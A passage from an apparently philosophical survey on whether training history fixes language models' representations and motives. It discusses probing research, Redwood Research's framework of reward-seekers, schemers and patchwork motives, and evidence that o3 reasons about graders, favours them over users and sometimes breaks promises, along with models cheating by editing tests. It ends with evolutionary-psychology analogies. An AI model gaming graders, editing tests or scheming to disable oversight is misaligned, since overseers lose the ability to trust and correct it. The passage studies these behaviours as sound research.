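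Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough, and their best cases are board games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, describes one such experiment, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a probe might work out the board itself from a record of the moves, the researchers also edited the activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model also did equally well in a quarter of the game's possibilities that they had left out of the training data.

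Weight configurations can have different functions even if, as Goldstein and Levinstein claim, the function of weights depends on their role in reducing the loss. Just as an organ's function is whatever it did that increased fitness, a configuration's function is whatever it did that reduced the loss. In the Othello model, this included tracking the board. Goldstein and Levinstein reason this way in reply to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat statistical patterns without representing anything. They say that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text, so training on prediction can select for it. They acknowledge that weight changes, unlike mutations, aren't random, but they don't think this matters for theories of content.

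### Selection for linguistic adequacy

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023; published in 2026) accepts that training involves real selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its survival depends on the same world that its visual states are about. Developers training a language model, by contrast, select for acceptable text. Human raters know about the world and mark down false answers, but they do so by comparing the text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's only connection with the world comes from the raters.

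Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and "heavy" applies to different things. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and it will change only when someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world, not the world itself.

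Borrowed standards don't seem to be what would prevent a model from having content. A police dog learns to find drugs because its handler rewards it for finding them. The dog has no use for drugs and gets its standard of success entirely from the handler, but few people would deny that something in its brain indicates drugs. Unlike the model, though, the dog can smell what it is looking for. Cojocariu makes a separate argument from this kind of difference: a fly controls the frog's visual state from moment to moment, while fire is only a distant cause of a model's states about fire. But if that rules out content, it's hard to see how a person could think about an ancient city after only reading about it. Cojocariu would answer that the reader has a lifetime of other encounters to connect the words to.

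The objection is also weaker for some newer training methods. When the coding assistant's reward depends on whether its program runs, no rater judges the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training selects some internal states because they help produce a result in the physical world.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) raises a different worry, that structural correspondences are too common to create content by themselves. A structural correspondence is a match between two patterns of relations, as when distances on a map match distances on the ground. Researchers have found many of these in language models. For example, colour words produce patterns of activity whose similarities roughly match those between the colours. Williams argues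 that such matches matter only if the model's processing is sensitive to the internal pattern, and if the model's success at its task depends on how well the pattern matches the thing in question. We have to know the model's task to apply this test, and Williams follows Shea in looking for the answer in its training.

If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a language model asked for the capital would still answer "Warsaw". If the model had only been pretrained, its task would be to produce probable text, and it would have succeeded, because "Warsaw" would still be the most probable answer. If developers had also trained it on human judgements of accuracy, its task would include giving true answers, and it would have failed. This suggests that the model on Mars can also be understood as giving false advice about fresh air, in which case the advice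 has content, because only something with content can be false. On a theory like Shea's, a standard set by past training can still apply after the world has changed, just as the toad's state is false when an experimenter rolls a pellet past.

But even if a model has the task of giving true answers, we don't yet know what its internal states represent. It might work out capitals from an internal pattern that matches the real relation between countries and their capitals, or from one that matches how often the names occur together in text. These two relations usually give the same answer, so Williams proposes to find out which one the model represents by using cases where they probably differ, such as Australia, whose name may appear more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers would adjust the pattern to fit one relation better, then the other, and compare how each change affects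 the model's success.

Yida Chen and colleagues came close to such an experiment in 2023. They pushed two models' internal activity away from the values that matched a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. Williams argues that the experiment should have measured how probable the models' answers were, rather than how accurate, because the models had only been pretrained. Williams adds that the researchers didn't test the rival pattern based on how words occur together.

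The evidence about contents is strongest for the Othello model. Its internal states correlate with the board, affect its moves, and plausibly exist because tracking the board helped the model predict moves. Anyone who accepts a theory like Shea's, and accepts that gradient descent can stabilise a disposition in the required way, has good reason to say those states represent the board. For cities, capitals and most other things people discuss with chatbots, some states probably represent more than text, but researchers haven't shown which ones do or exactly what they represent.

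### From contents to goals

The case that trained networks have goals is weaker than the case that they have representations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue confidently that language models have representations, but in the 2026 version of their paper they leave it open whether the models have desires or lasting goals. They count coding agents as striking new evidence for goals, since these systems break a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. As evidence against, they note that the goal usually comes from the user's instructions, that each session starts afresh, and that pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions may each push the model in a different direction. They think the most serious problem may be that small changes in the wording of a request can change what a model does.

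They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the varied behaviour might come from a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. These replies give us very different expectations about what a model will do in a new kind of conversation, and theories of content don't help us choose between them.

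Suppose, for example, that a state inside the coding assistant represents that a test expects the value 7, and that everyone agrees about this and about the training that caused it. An assistant whose goal is to pass the tests could use that state to write code that returns 7. An assistant whose goal is to do what the user asked could use the same state to notice that the test is wrong, because the right answer is 8, and tell the user.

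## The view that training history predicts motives without defining them

For someone who accepts only the evidential claim, the question about the coding assistant is how likely this training is to produce one that returns 7, and how likely it is to produce one that reports the faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose a way to think about such questions. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describe the proposal as mostly a repackaging of existing arguments.

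Their basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI system that affects its actions, perhaps only in some contexts. A pattern's *influence* is the extent to which the system's actions depend on it. They suggest, purely as an illustration, measuring this by removing the pattern and comparing the probabilities of the system's actions:

influence = sum over possible actions of p′ × ln(p′ / p)

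Here p is the probability of an action with the pattern in place, and p′ is its probability without the pattern. Suppose a test expects a wrong value, and the coding assistant returns that value 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when its component for finding expected values is disabled. The component's influence in this context is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.83. On a task with no tests, disabling the component may change nothing, in which case its influence is zero. In this sense, training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

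An *X-seeker* is a cognitive pattern that favours whichever actions it "believes" will lead to X. X can be as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris claim only that this description helps predict what the system does, not that anything inside the system looks like a motive or a belief. They also admit that the description can fit any system, since we could always say that the system seeks whatever action it takes in each context. So the description is only useful when one X covers many contexts.

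Fodor's objection that "flies" and "small, dark flying things" fit the same history seems less serious if history is only evidence of motives. Someone using it as evidence can treat the two descriptions as rival hypotheses and look for a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

### From action to influence

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects for one episode of training. Take a coding assistant whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges the code. A simplified version of the graph is:

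action → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence in deployment → effects of that influence

Deployment is the period when people use the system for real work. Reward leads to influence because the updates strengthen the patterns that produced well-rewarded actions. To estimate how strongly training favours a pattern, we work out which actions it would lead to and follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment. A motive is *fit* to the extent that the actions it leads to increase its influence in deployment.

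Finding X on the causal graph is often a quick way to judge the fitness of a motive to seek X. If a competent system seeks X, then X will probably increase, and so will some of its causes. Suppose the training software copies each reward into a log file, and the assistant wants the logged number to be high. Editing the log doesn't change the training update, so an assistant gains no influence by doing it. But if the assistant can't reach the log, it can only raise the number by earning more reward, and training will favour the motive. The fitness of a motive can therefore depend on what the system is able to do.

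### Three kinds of motive that are equally fit

On this graph, three very different kinds of motive come out as equally fit.

A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something that comes just before selection on the graph. The best-known example is a reward-seeker. Another is an influence-seeker, which wants influence in deployment itself. Developers could in principle tell the two apart with an "honest test", truthfully offering the system a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts the offer even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, whereas an influence-seeker turns it down to avoid being caught.

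Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, adds systems that care only about the return on their current action, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With a single reward at the end of each episode and no discounting, such a system behaves just like a reward-seeker. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps later adds only about 3.5 to the return, so the system would prefer an immediate reward of 5, while a reward-seeker would wait for the 10.

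A *schemer* wants something that being selected would help bring about. The usual example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It wants power to achieve this, so it wants to be deployed and earns a high reward during training. In practice, schemers may be slightly less fit than this suggests, because they might give up reward for a chance to copy themselves out of the laboratory, or mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught.

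The third possibility is a patchwork of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. The assistant might want to match expected values when it sees a test file, want to impress the judge when there is one, and otherwise follow habits of good style. Some of the patches needn't be goals at all. A patchwork does badly when training introduces a kind of task it has no patch for. If the system can still work out what would score well there, the training update strengthens that more general ability to pursue a score. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a few patches could be enough.

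A schemer, a reward-seeker and a patchwork tuned to the training tasks all behave the same way in training, including cheating wherever cheating is rewarded, but they differ afterwards. As Mallen explains in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a schemer in deployment would often try to take power from people, for example by disabling oversight. A patchwork is unlikely to pursue completely new kinds of strategies. A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict when no reward is available. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it may carry on as though it were still in training, because it might still be in training.

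### Why the intended motive is usually less fit

The motive that developers intended isn't among these three. An assistant that does what the user asked loses reward whenever a test checks for a wrong value or the judge scores code that looks good above code that works.

Flaws in reward functions are normal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. For example, if developers reward thorough comments because these usually help users, an assistant can earn reward by writing thorough comments that help nobody.

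Developers can respond by fixing the rewards. They can also change the instructions to request the rewarded behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting. If the instructions say "make the tests pass, even if they look wrong", an assistant that follows instructions can return 7 without losing reward. In theory, developers could also intend the system to care about a consequence of its being selected, such as good behaviour in deployment. That motive would be as fit as a schemer's, for the same reason. But Mallen, replying to comments on the original post, considers even a well-meaning schemer worrying because it would play along with training to protect its values from correction.

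### Implicit priors

Fitness alone doesn't determine which motives an AI ends up with, because different motives can be equally fit and training rarely continues long enough to remove all the less fit ones. The other half of the framework is therefore implicit priors, Mallen and Shlegeris's term for everything other than the selection of behaviour that makes a motive more or less likely.

The most obvious influence on a model's motives is pretraining, which gives a language model habits from human text before reinforcement learning begins. In current models these habits still have a large effect. They may favour the intended motive, particularly if a developer's published account of the model's character makes that motive prominent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) go further and treat the assistant as a character that pretraining supplies and later training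 refines.

Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one goal that applies everywhere might take fewer weights to encode than a long list of patches. But "simple" here usually describes only the goal, and a model may need complicated machinery to act on a simple goal.

Speed, by contrast, favors habits. A habit produces the right action at once, while a reward-seeker has to work out what will score well, and a schemer has to work out why scoring well serves its long-term plans. One commenter on the original post objected that slowness can only count against a pattern by lowering its reward, which would make speed part of fitness. Mallen accepted this for some cases, such as a penalty on long answers. But a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before producing each token, whatever the reward.

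There are also far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to earn reward. If each goal were equally likely, schemers would be much more common. Another commenter replied that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, since nobody has shown that training is equally likely to produce each goal. *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect training to favor reward-seekers. A schemer needs some mechanism for abandoning reward when another plan would serve it better, and if training never exercises that mechanism, it may gradually disappear and leave a plain reward-seeker.

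Finally, the order of events in training may matter. If an assistant is penalised a few times early on for a crude way of cheating, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible, and say that if it is strong, their framework won't help much in predicting motives.

### A worked example

Mallen and Shlegeris loosely compare their framework to Bayesian inference, with fitness updating a prior. A toy formula shows how the two parts interact:

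weight after training ∝ prior weight × e^(k × average reward)

The number k represents how strongly training selects. When rewards are fixed, the equation has the same form as the replicator equation that biologists use to model competing types.

Suppose one programming task in ten has a test that expects a wrong value. A model with the intended motive fails those tasks and earns an average reward of 0.90, while a reward-seeking model earns 1.00. If the prior weights are 0.6 for the intended motive and 0.1 for reward-seeking, the ratio of reward-seeking to the intended motive is (0.1/0.6) × e^(0.1k). This is 0.17 when k is 0, 0.45 when k is 10 and 1.23 when k is 20. Reward-seeking overtakes the intended motive when k is about 18.

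If the developers repaired half of the faulty tests, the intended motive would earn 0.95, and the ratio at k = 20 would be 0.45 again. If they repaired all of them, the two motives would earn the same, and the ratio would stay at 0.17 regardless of how strong the selection was.

The remaining prior weight of 0.3 now goes to a patchwork that copies wrong values in most of the test formats it has encountered and earns 0.97.

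| Motive | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | 60% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| Reward-seeking | 10% | 18% | 29% | 50% |
| Patchwork | 30% | 41% | 48% | 45% |

At k = 20 the patchwork has the most weight, although reward-seeking is fitter. Someone who predicted the fittest motive would be wrong until k reached about 37. But nobody knows how to measure the priors or k for a real system, so the example only illustrates how the considerations trade off and can't be used as a forecast.

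The calculation also fails because it gives reward-seeking its full 1.00 from the start, as if the assistant regularly tried returning wrong values. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in which models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. But Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks on which models could score highly by taking unintended actions, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did so. These results may be compatible, since longer training on more varied tasks gives a model more chances to find an exploit.

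The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose the assistant can't at first guess how its graders work, so reward-seeking earns only 0.85 during the first half of training and 1.00 during the second. At a total k of 20, the ratio is then 0.27 instead of 1.23. If the system keeps learning after deployment, we also have to say which moment the prediction is for. In a follow-up, Mallen concedes that the framework leaves out reflection, and that a system's own deliberation might be the main cause of its motives.

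An update can change behaviour without changing a motive. An assistant that loses reward for refusing to return a wrong value might come to believe that its developers want wrong values in such cases. It would then return them because it was still trying to do what the developers want, and it would go back to refusing if they convinced it that they didn't want wrong values.

Lastly, developers inspect and revise the models they train. If an honest test exposes a reward-seeker and they discard it, its weight falls to zero regardless of k. This can favour the intended motive, but it can also favour influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to pass the inspection. If developers train directly against the test, they may get a reward-seeker that has learned not to believe the test's offers.

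### Whether reward becomes a goal

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot by strengthening the computations that led to the press, which are about recognising and picking up rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could seize the button, but it has no motive to, because training has never strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of updates.

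Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for reward must produce systems that seek reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red thing in its environment, then training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris can accept nearly all of this. Turner's robot has a patchwork of motives, which is one of their three kinds. They and Turner still disagree about how likely reward-seeking is. Turner's original premise that the system knows nothing about reward when its training begins was true of the robot but doesn't hold for language models. A language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner has since accepted this and withdrawn an argument that depended on the premise,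 but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. By that standard, returning 7 to pass a test doesn't show that an assistant seeks reward, because the assistant may only have found an unintended way to complete the task.

### Evidence from heavily trained models

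In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the model increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. This happened in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since the rate also rose on a task where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. Later alignment training reduced the share of samples containing such reasoning from 54.9% to 2.7% on one task, barely changed it on another (62.1% to 58.3%), and raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% on a third.

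Thinking about a grader is different from acting for its approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the second directly by changing what models believed about their graders:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second set reversed the preferences.
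2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what each party prefers, never an AI acting on it.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

The conflict between the grader's taste and the users' matters because a model told only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and adopt the style to please them.

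They tried this on four versions of o3 saved at different points in the same training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. When neither party was the grader, how strongly the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

The researchers then wrote documents about honesty. One set taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other taught the reverse. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from the first set and 9% after the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early version. The late version had broken the promise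 about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so it mainly changed by becoming more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

The absolute size of a gap is hard to interpret, because when Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, the method still measured a slight lean towards the grader on three out of four sets of tasks. The increase over training is better evidence, because a bias in the documents would affect early and late versions alike, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also measured an increase in two models that Redwood Research had trained on tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

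Fixed habits don't explain this well, because the models followed preferences they had only just learned about, some as arbitrary as a liking for single quotation marks. Still, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that reward has instilled, and suggests that much of the bad behaviour users meet in everyday work is reflex. Users can get a model to agree that they dislike a habit, yet the model keeps doing it, which would be odd if it were adapting to please someone. When one of the researchers behind the measurement objected, the author agreed that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and said the claim was about which contexts lead them to do so.

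*RL creates split personas* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever character earns reward in a given context. That could explain why models that usually behave well have sometimes broken into real computer systems during evaluations. In the paper's example, a model trained to give one-token answers whenever a prompt contains the word "banana" needn't imagine a grader who wants such answers. The author concedes that split characters don't explain why models talk more about graders as training goes on, and guesses that "the grader would want this" may be a convenient excuse for whatever the model has learned to do.

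The two readings overlap, because a reward-seeking motive can be one part of a patchwork of motives. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular range of tasks, and their results are consistent with a motive that is active in coding and test-like settings but mostly inactive in ordinary conversation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) similarly describes current systems' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

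None of these experiments separates a reward-seeker from a schemer. A model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and a model that wants it in order to reach deployment would both follow the grader's preferences, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Asking the model doesn't help much either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes an attempt to tell the two apart. Almost any prompt that touched on reward led the model to reason at length about the test's real purpose, with so many layers of guessing that the transcripts would support nearly any interpretation.

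## Evolutionary psychology as a precedent for inferring motives from selection

Psychologists tried to infer motives from selection long before anyone applied the idea to language models. Evolutionary psychology took shape in the 1980s, largely through the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, treat the mind as a set of information-processing machines that evolved by natural selection to solve the problems of hunter-gatherer life. Like Mallen and Shlegeris, they infer a system's motives from what selection favoured, but they can check their inferences against decades of experiments.

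### From an ancestral problem to a mechanism

Nobody can watch the selection that shaped the human mind, and looking at a brain doesn't reveal what its mechanisms are for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes how the field gets around this, using a method known as functional analysis. In outline, a researcher does the following:

1. Name a problem that our ancestors faced over many generations and that affected how many offspring they left.
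2. Work out what would have solved it, given the information available at the time.
3. Predict a mechanism that does this, in enough detail for the prediction to fail.
4. Test people today for the mechanism, and compare it with rival explanations.

For Cosmides and Tooby, the environment relevant to an adaptation is the mix of selection pressures that produced it, so the relevant period differs between adaptations. The light that shaped vertebrate eyes stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, but the conditions that led human fathers to feed their children may be only about two million years old.

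The third step predicts a mechanism rather than a desire for descendants. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The theoretical foundations of evolutionary psychology*, hold that organisms execute adaptations and don't pursue fitness as such. An animal could hardly pursue fitness directly, because the effect of its choices on its number of descendants appears only after its death. The right choice also depends on the problem. It is good to help a sister but bad to mate with her, so neither a general attraction to relatives nor a general aversion would work. Selection could only favour mechanisms that responded to something an animal can detect, such as a sweet taste or a familiar face, and that usually led to offspring under the conditions of the time. If conditions change, the mechanism keeps responding to the same things.

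### Catching cheaters

Trading favours can evolve only if traders avoid partners who take a benefit and give nothing back. Otherwise the cheaters do best and their genes spread. Cosmides and Tooby therefore predicted that people would have a mechanism specifically for detecting cheaters, rather than broken rules in general.

They tested this with the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle from the 1960s. In one version, each of four cards describes a trip, with the destination on one side and the means of transport on the other. The visible sides read "Boston", "Arlington", "subway" and "cab". People must choose the cards that could show someone breaking the rule "If a person goes into Boston, that person takes the subway". The answer is "Boston" and "cab". Fewer than a quarter of people get such puzzles right, but 65–80% do when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet some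 requirement.

The difference doesn't depend on familiar rules. In experiments published in 1989, Cosmides invented a culture in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo, a sign that he is married. About three-quarters of people solved this puzzle, compared with roughly a fifth for an equally strange rule that involved no exchange. Cosmides then reversed the rule to read "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". Logically, people should now check the men with tattoos and the men not eating cassava. Most still checked the men without tattoos and the men eating cassava, which is logically wrong but would catch a cheater.

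Other psychologists had rival explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people learn a general schema for permissions, which covers trade, safety rules and age limits. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that the wording of a puzzle can make the right cards seem relevant, and they got most people to answer correctly on a rule that imposed no obligation. The philosopher David Buller argued that the two kinds of puzzle aren't comparable, because the rule about Boston describes what people do and the one about cassava is a requirement they must follow. People may just reason better about obligations.

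Cosmides, Tooby and their colleagues reply in the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?* that the evidence refutes Buller's explanation. Part of that evidence comes from a man with brain damage, tested in 2002. He solved 70% of puzzles about safety rules, such as wearing gloves for a dangerous job, but only 39% of those about exchange. People without the damage did about equally well on both. Safety rules also impose obligations, so if a single ability handled all reasoning about obligations, the damage should have impaired his performance on both kinds of puzzle or on neither.

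This is good evidence that the two kinds of reasoning are partly separate, although it comes from one patient. It doesn't refute Sperber's result that people can do well on these puzzles without any cheating to detect, and it doesn't show where the mechanism came from. Shiwiar villagers in Ecuador, who live by hunting and gardening, detected cheaters about as well as Harvard students did, but children everywhere trade things and get cheated, so they might all learn the skill.

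### Recognising siblings

Mating with a sibling is costly, because close relatives often carry the same harmful recessive genes. Helping one can pay, for a similar reason. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between the two, b is the benefit to the relative's reproduction and c is the cost to the helper's. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so selection favours help that costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3, because 1.5 is greater than 1. A step-sibling has an r of 0, so no amount of benefit is enough.

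People can't perceive genetic relatedness. Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reasoned that the mind must estimate it from cues that tracked kinship among foragers. A child who sees its mother caring for a newborn has excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. The baby can't have seen their mother caring for the older child as a newborn, so it needs another cue. Lieberman and her colleagues proposed the number of years the two live together while growing up. They also predicted that a single estimate would control both altruism and sexual aversion.

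In 2007 they published a study of more than 600 people. The participants reported how long they had lived with each sibling and whether they had been there when their mother cared for that sibling as a baby. To measure altruism, the researchers asked about recent favours and willingness to donate a kidney. To measure aversion, they asked how disgusting the participants found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was.

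Among participants who hadn't seen the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling for more years showed more altruism and more aversion. Among participants who had seen the sibling as a newborn, altruism and aversion were both high, and the number of years made little difference. The cues even predicted feelings about step-siblings and adopted siblings who participants knew were unrelated to them. Later studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina also found that both cues predicted altruism.

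The result for unrelated siblings is what we would expect from Tooby and Cosmides's claim about fitness. Someone who wanted to spread their genes would lose interest in helping a brother after learning that he was adopted. The participants' motives instead followed the cues, which usually accompanied shared genes in ancestral families.

The study relied on self-reports and did not randomly assign children to see a newborn. Those who see one are almost always the older child, who might feel protective for other reasons. But this wouldn't easily explain why shared years matter so much more for the younger child, or why sexual disgust follows the same pattern as favours. Edvard Westermarck had already proposed in 1891 that growing up together prevents attraction. The evolutionary reasoning added maternal care as a cue, its priority over shared years, and the link with altruism. These additions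 make the study a better test of the method than the card puzzles, where several other theories predicted much the same results.

### How much anyone knows about ancestral problems

Buller's book *Adapting Minds* (2005) criticizes much more than the research on cheaters. In *Psyching Out Evolutionary Psychology*, an interview in Scientific American, Buller also disputes the evidence for some of the field's best-known conclusions, such as that men have evolved to prefer young women and women to prefer high-status men. The deeper objection is that we know too little about the problems our ancestors faced to infer from them which psychological traits evolved.

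Our ancestors had to choose mates, for example, but "choose a good mate" is too vague for us to infer what mechanism would have done it. To be more exact, we'd need to know how they lived, what they already wanted and how they treated one another, and those are largely facts about the psychology we're trying to discover. Skulls don't preserve motives, and the other human-like species that might have helped us reconstruct them are extinct. The field also needs many such reconstructions because, on Buller's summary, it holds that the mind contains "hundreds or thousands" of modules, each adapted to a specific problem. Downes, in *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*, calls the criticisms in Buller's book "carefully argued and devastating".

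Tooby and Cosmides think researchers know a lot about our ancestors, including that they had two sexes, nursed their young, lived among snakes and big cats, and had children who suffered if their parents were siblings. In *Debunking Adapting Minds*, Edouard Machery and Clark Barrett conclude that Buller's critique of evolutionary psychology fails and that most of its theoretical objections are mistaken.

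Evolutionary psychologists can also reply that a mistaken guess about the past will fail when they test it. This is fair, but if the confirmation comes from the experiment, a hypothesis about ancestral life is mainly a source of ideas. It makes an idea more credible only to the extent that we're confident about the ancestral problem. In the sibling study, nobody doubts the facts about nursing and inbreeding, and they lead to an unusually specific prediction. Buller's objection has more force against claims about mate choice, where a slightly different story about ancestral society would predict different preferences.

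### Whether the present mechanism is the ancestral one

Even a perfect knowledge of ancestral problems wouldn't satisfy the philosopher Subrena Smith. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), Smith sets out what she calls the matching problem. To explain a present-day mechanism by past selection, a psychologist has to show that:

- it corresponds to a mechanism that selection favoured in our ancestors,
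- it descends from that mechanism, and
- it still has the same function.

Smith argues that evolutionary psychology as it stands is impossible, because its practitioners have no way to show that a modern behavior and a similar ancestral one come from the same inherited mechanism. For example, someone today might be angry with a flatmate who hasn't paid the rent, much as an ancestor was angry with a hunting partner who kept all the meat, but the modern tenant might be relying on general intelligence and things learned at school. Writing for ProSocial World (2020), Smith adds that evolutionary psychologists haven't shown that our DNA contains specific psychological programs at all. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung extends the argument to theories of mental disorder, such as those in which a disorder arises because an old mechanism doesn't suit modern conditions.

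In *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replies that Smith's standard is too strict and that researchers can make progress by comparing species and testing predictions. Another reply on ProSocial World points out that a hypothesis we can't test might still be true, so Smith's argument doesn't support the rival view that the mind is mostly a general-purpose learner. It also uses Smith's own account of good evolutionary inference to answer him. If related species share a mechanism, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, so comparing them gives us evidence about that ancestor's mind even without fossil evidence of it.

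How well this works depends on the mechanism. Many other mammals avoid mating with the animals they grew up with, so our ancestors probably did too. Human bargaining has much less to be compared with. A successful prediction is also some evidence of a match, because it would be surprising if reasoning about foragers' babies predicted who donates a kidney to whom when nothing had survived from the ancestral mechanism. Smith could answer that children might learn to feel attached to a baby they watch their mother care for. If so, the prediction about siblings would be just as useful, but a selected-effects theorist could no longer say that the attachment is for helping kin on the grounds that selection favoured it for that.

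### Sweeteners, contraception and AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human evolution as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their larger thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that by default we would lose control of a superhuman AI. The argument from evolution concerns the goals such a system would have.

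Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes, and they came to want food, sex and company. Enjoying sweet things used to lead people to nourishing food. Now people drink sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy, and use contraception to have sex without having children. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, uses the example of a squirrel to explain how this came about. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to store nuts was much easier to evolve, and it worked. Such urges can be crude. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored leaks they could see but not hear.

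The supplement argues that gradient descent also tends to select whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. Its example is that developers rewarded models for answers users liked, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which they act on even when a user is slipping into psychosis. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares stresses that a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them later became a large one, once people could manufacture biscuits and crisps.

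Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes two claims, and evolutionary psychology supports only the first. Tooby and Cosmides would agree that a system needn't want what selection favoured, as people's feelings about adopted siblings clearly show. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think that nobody could have foreseen what the system would want instead. Hanson (2025) paraphrases them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as saying that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like giant tails. Evolutionary psychology tries to make such predictions, and it had some success with siblings. Still, Lieberman and her colleagues were predicting responses to cues as old as the species, in an animal they already knew well. To predict the appeal of sucralose, someone would have had to foresee the chemistry as well as people's desire for sweetness.

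Hanson objects that the argument would give us the same reason to fear any change in minds, including changes in our own descendants. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence.

### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

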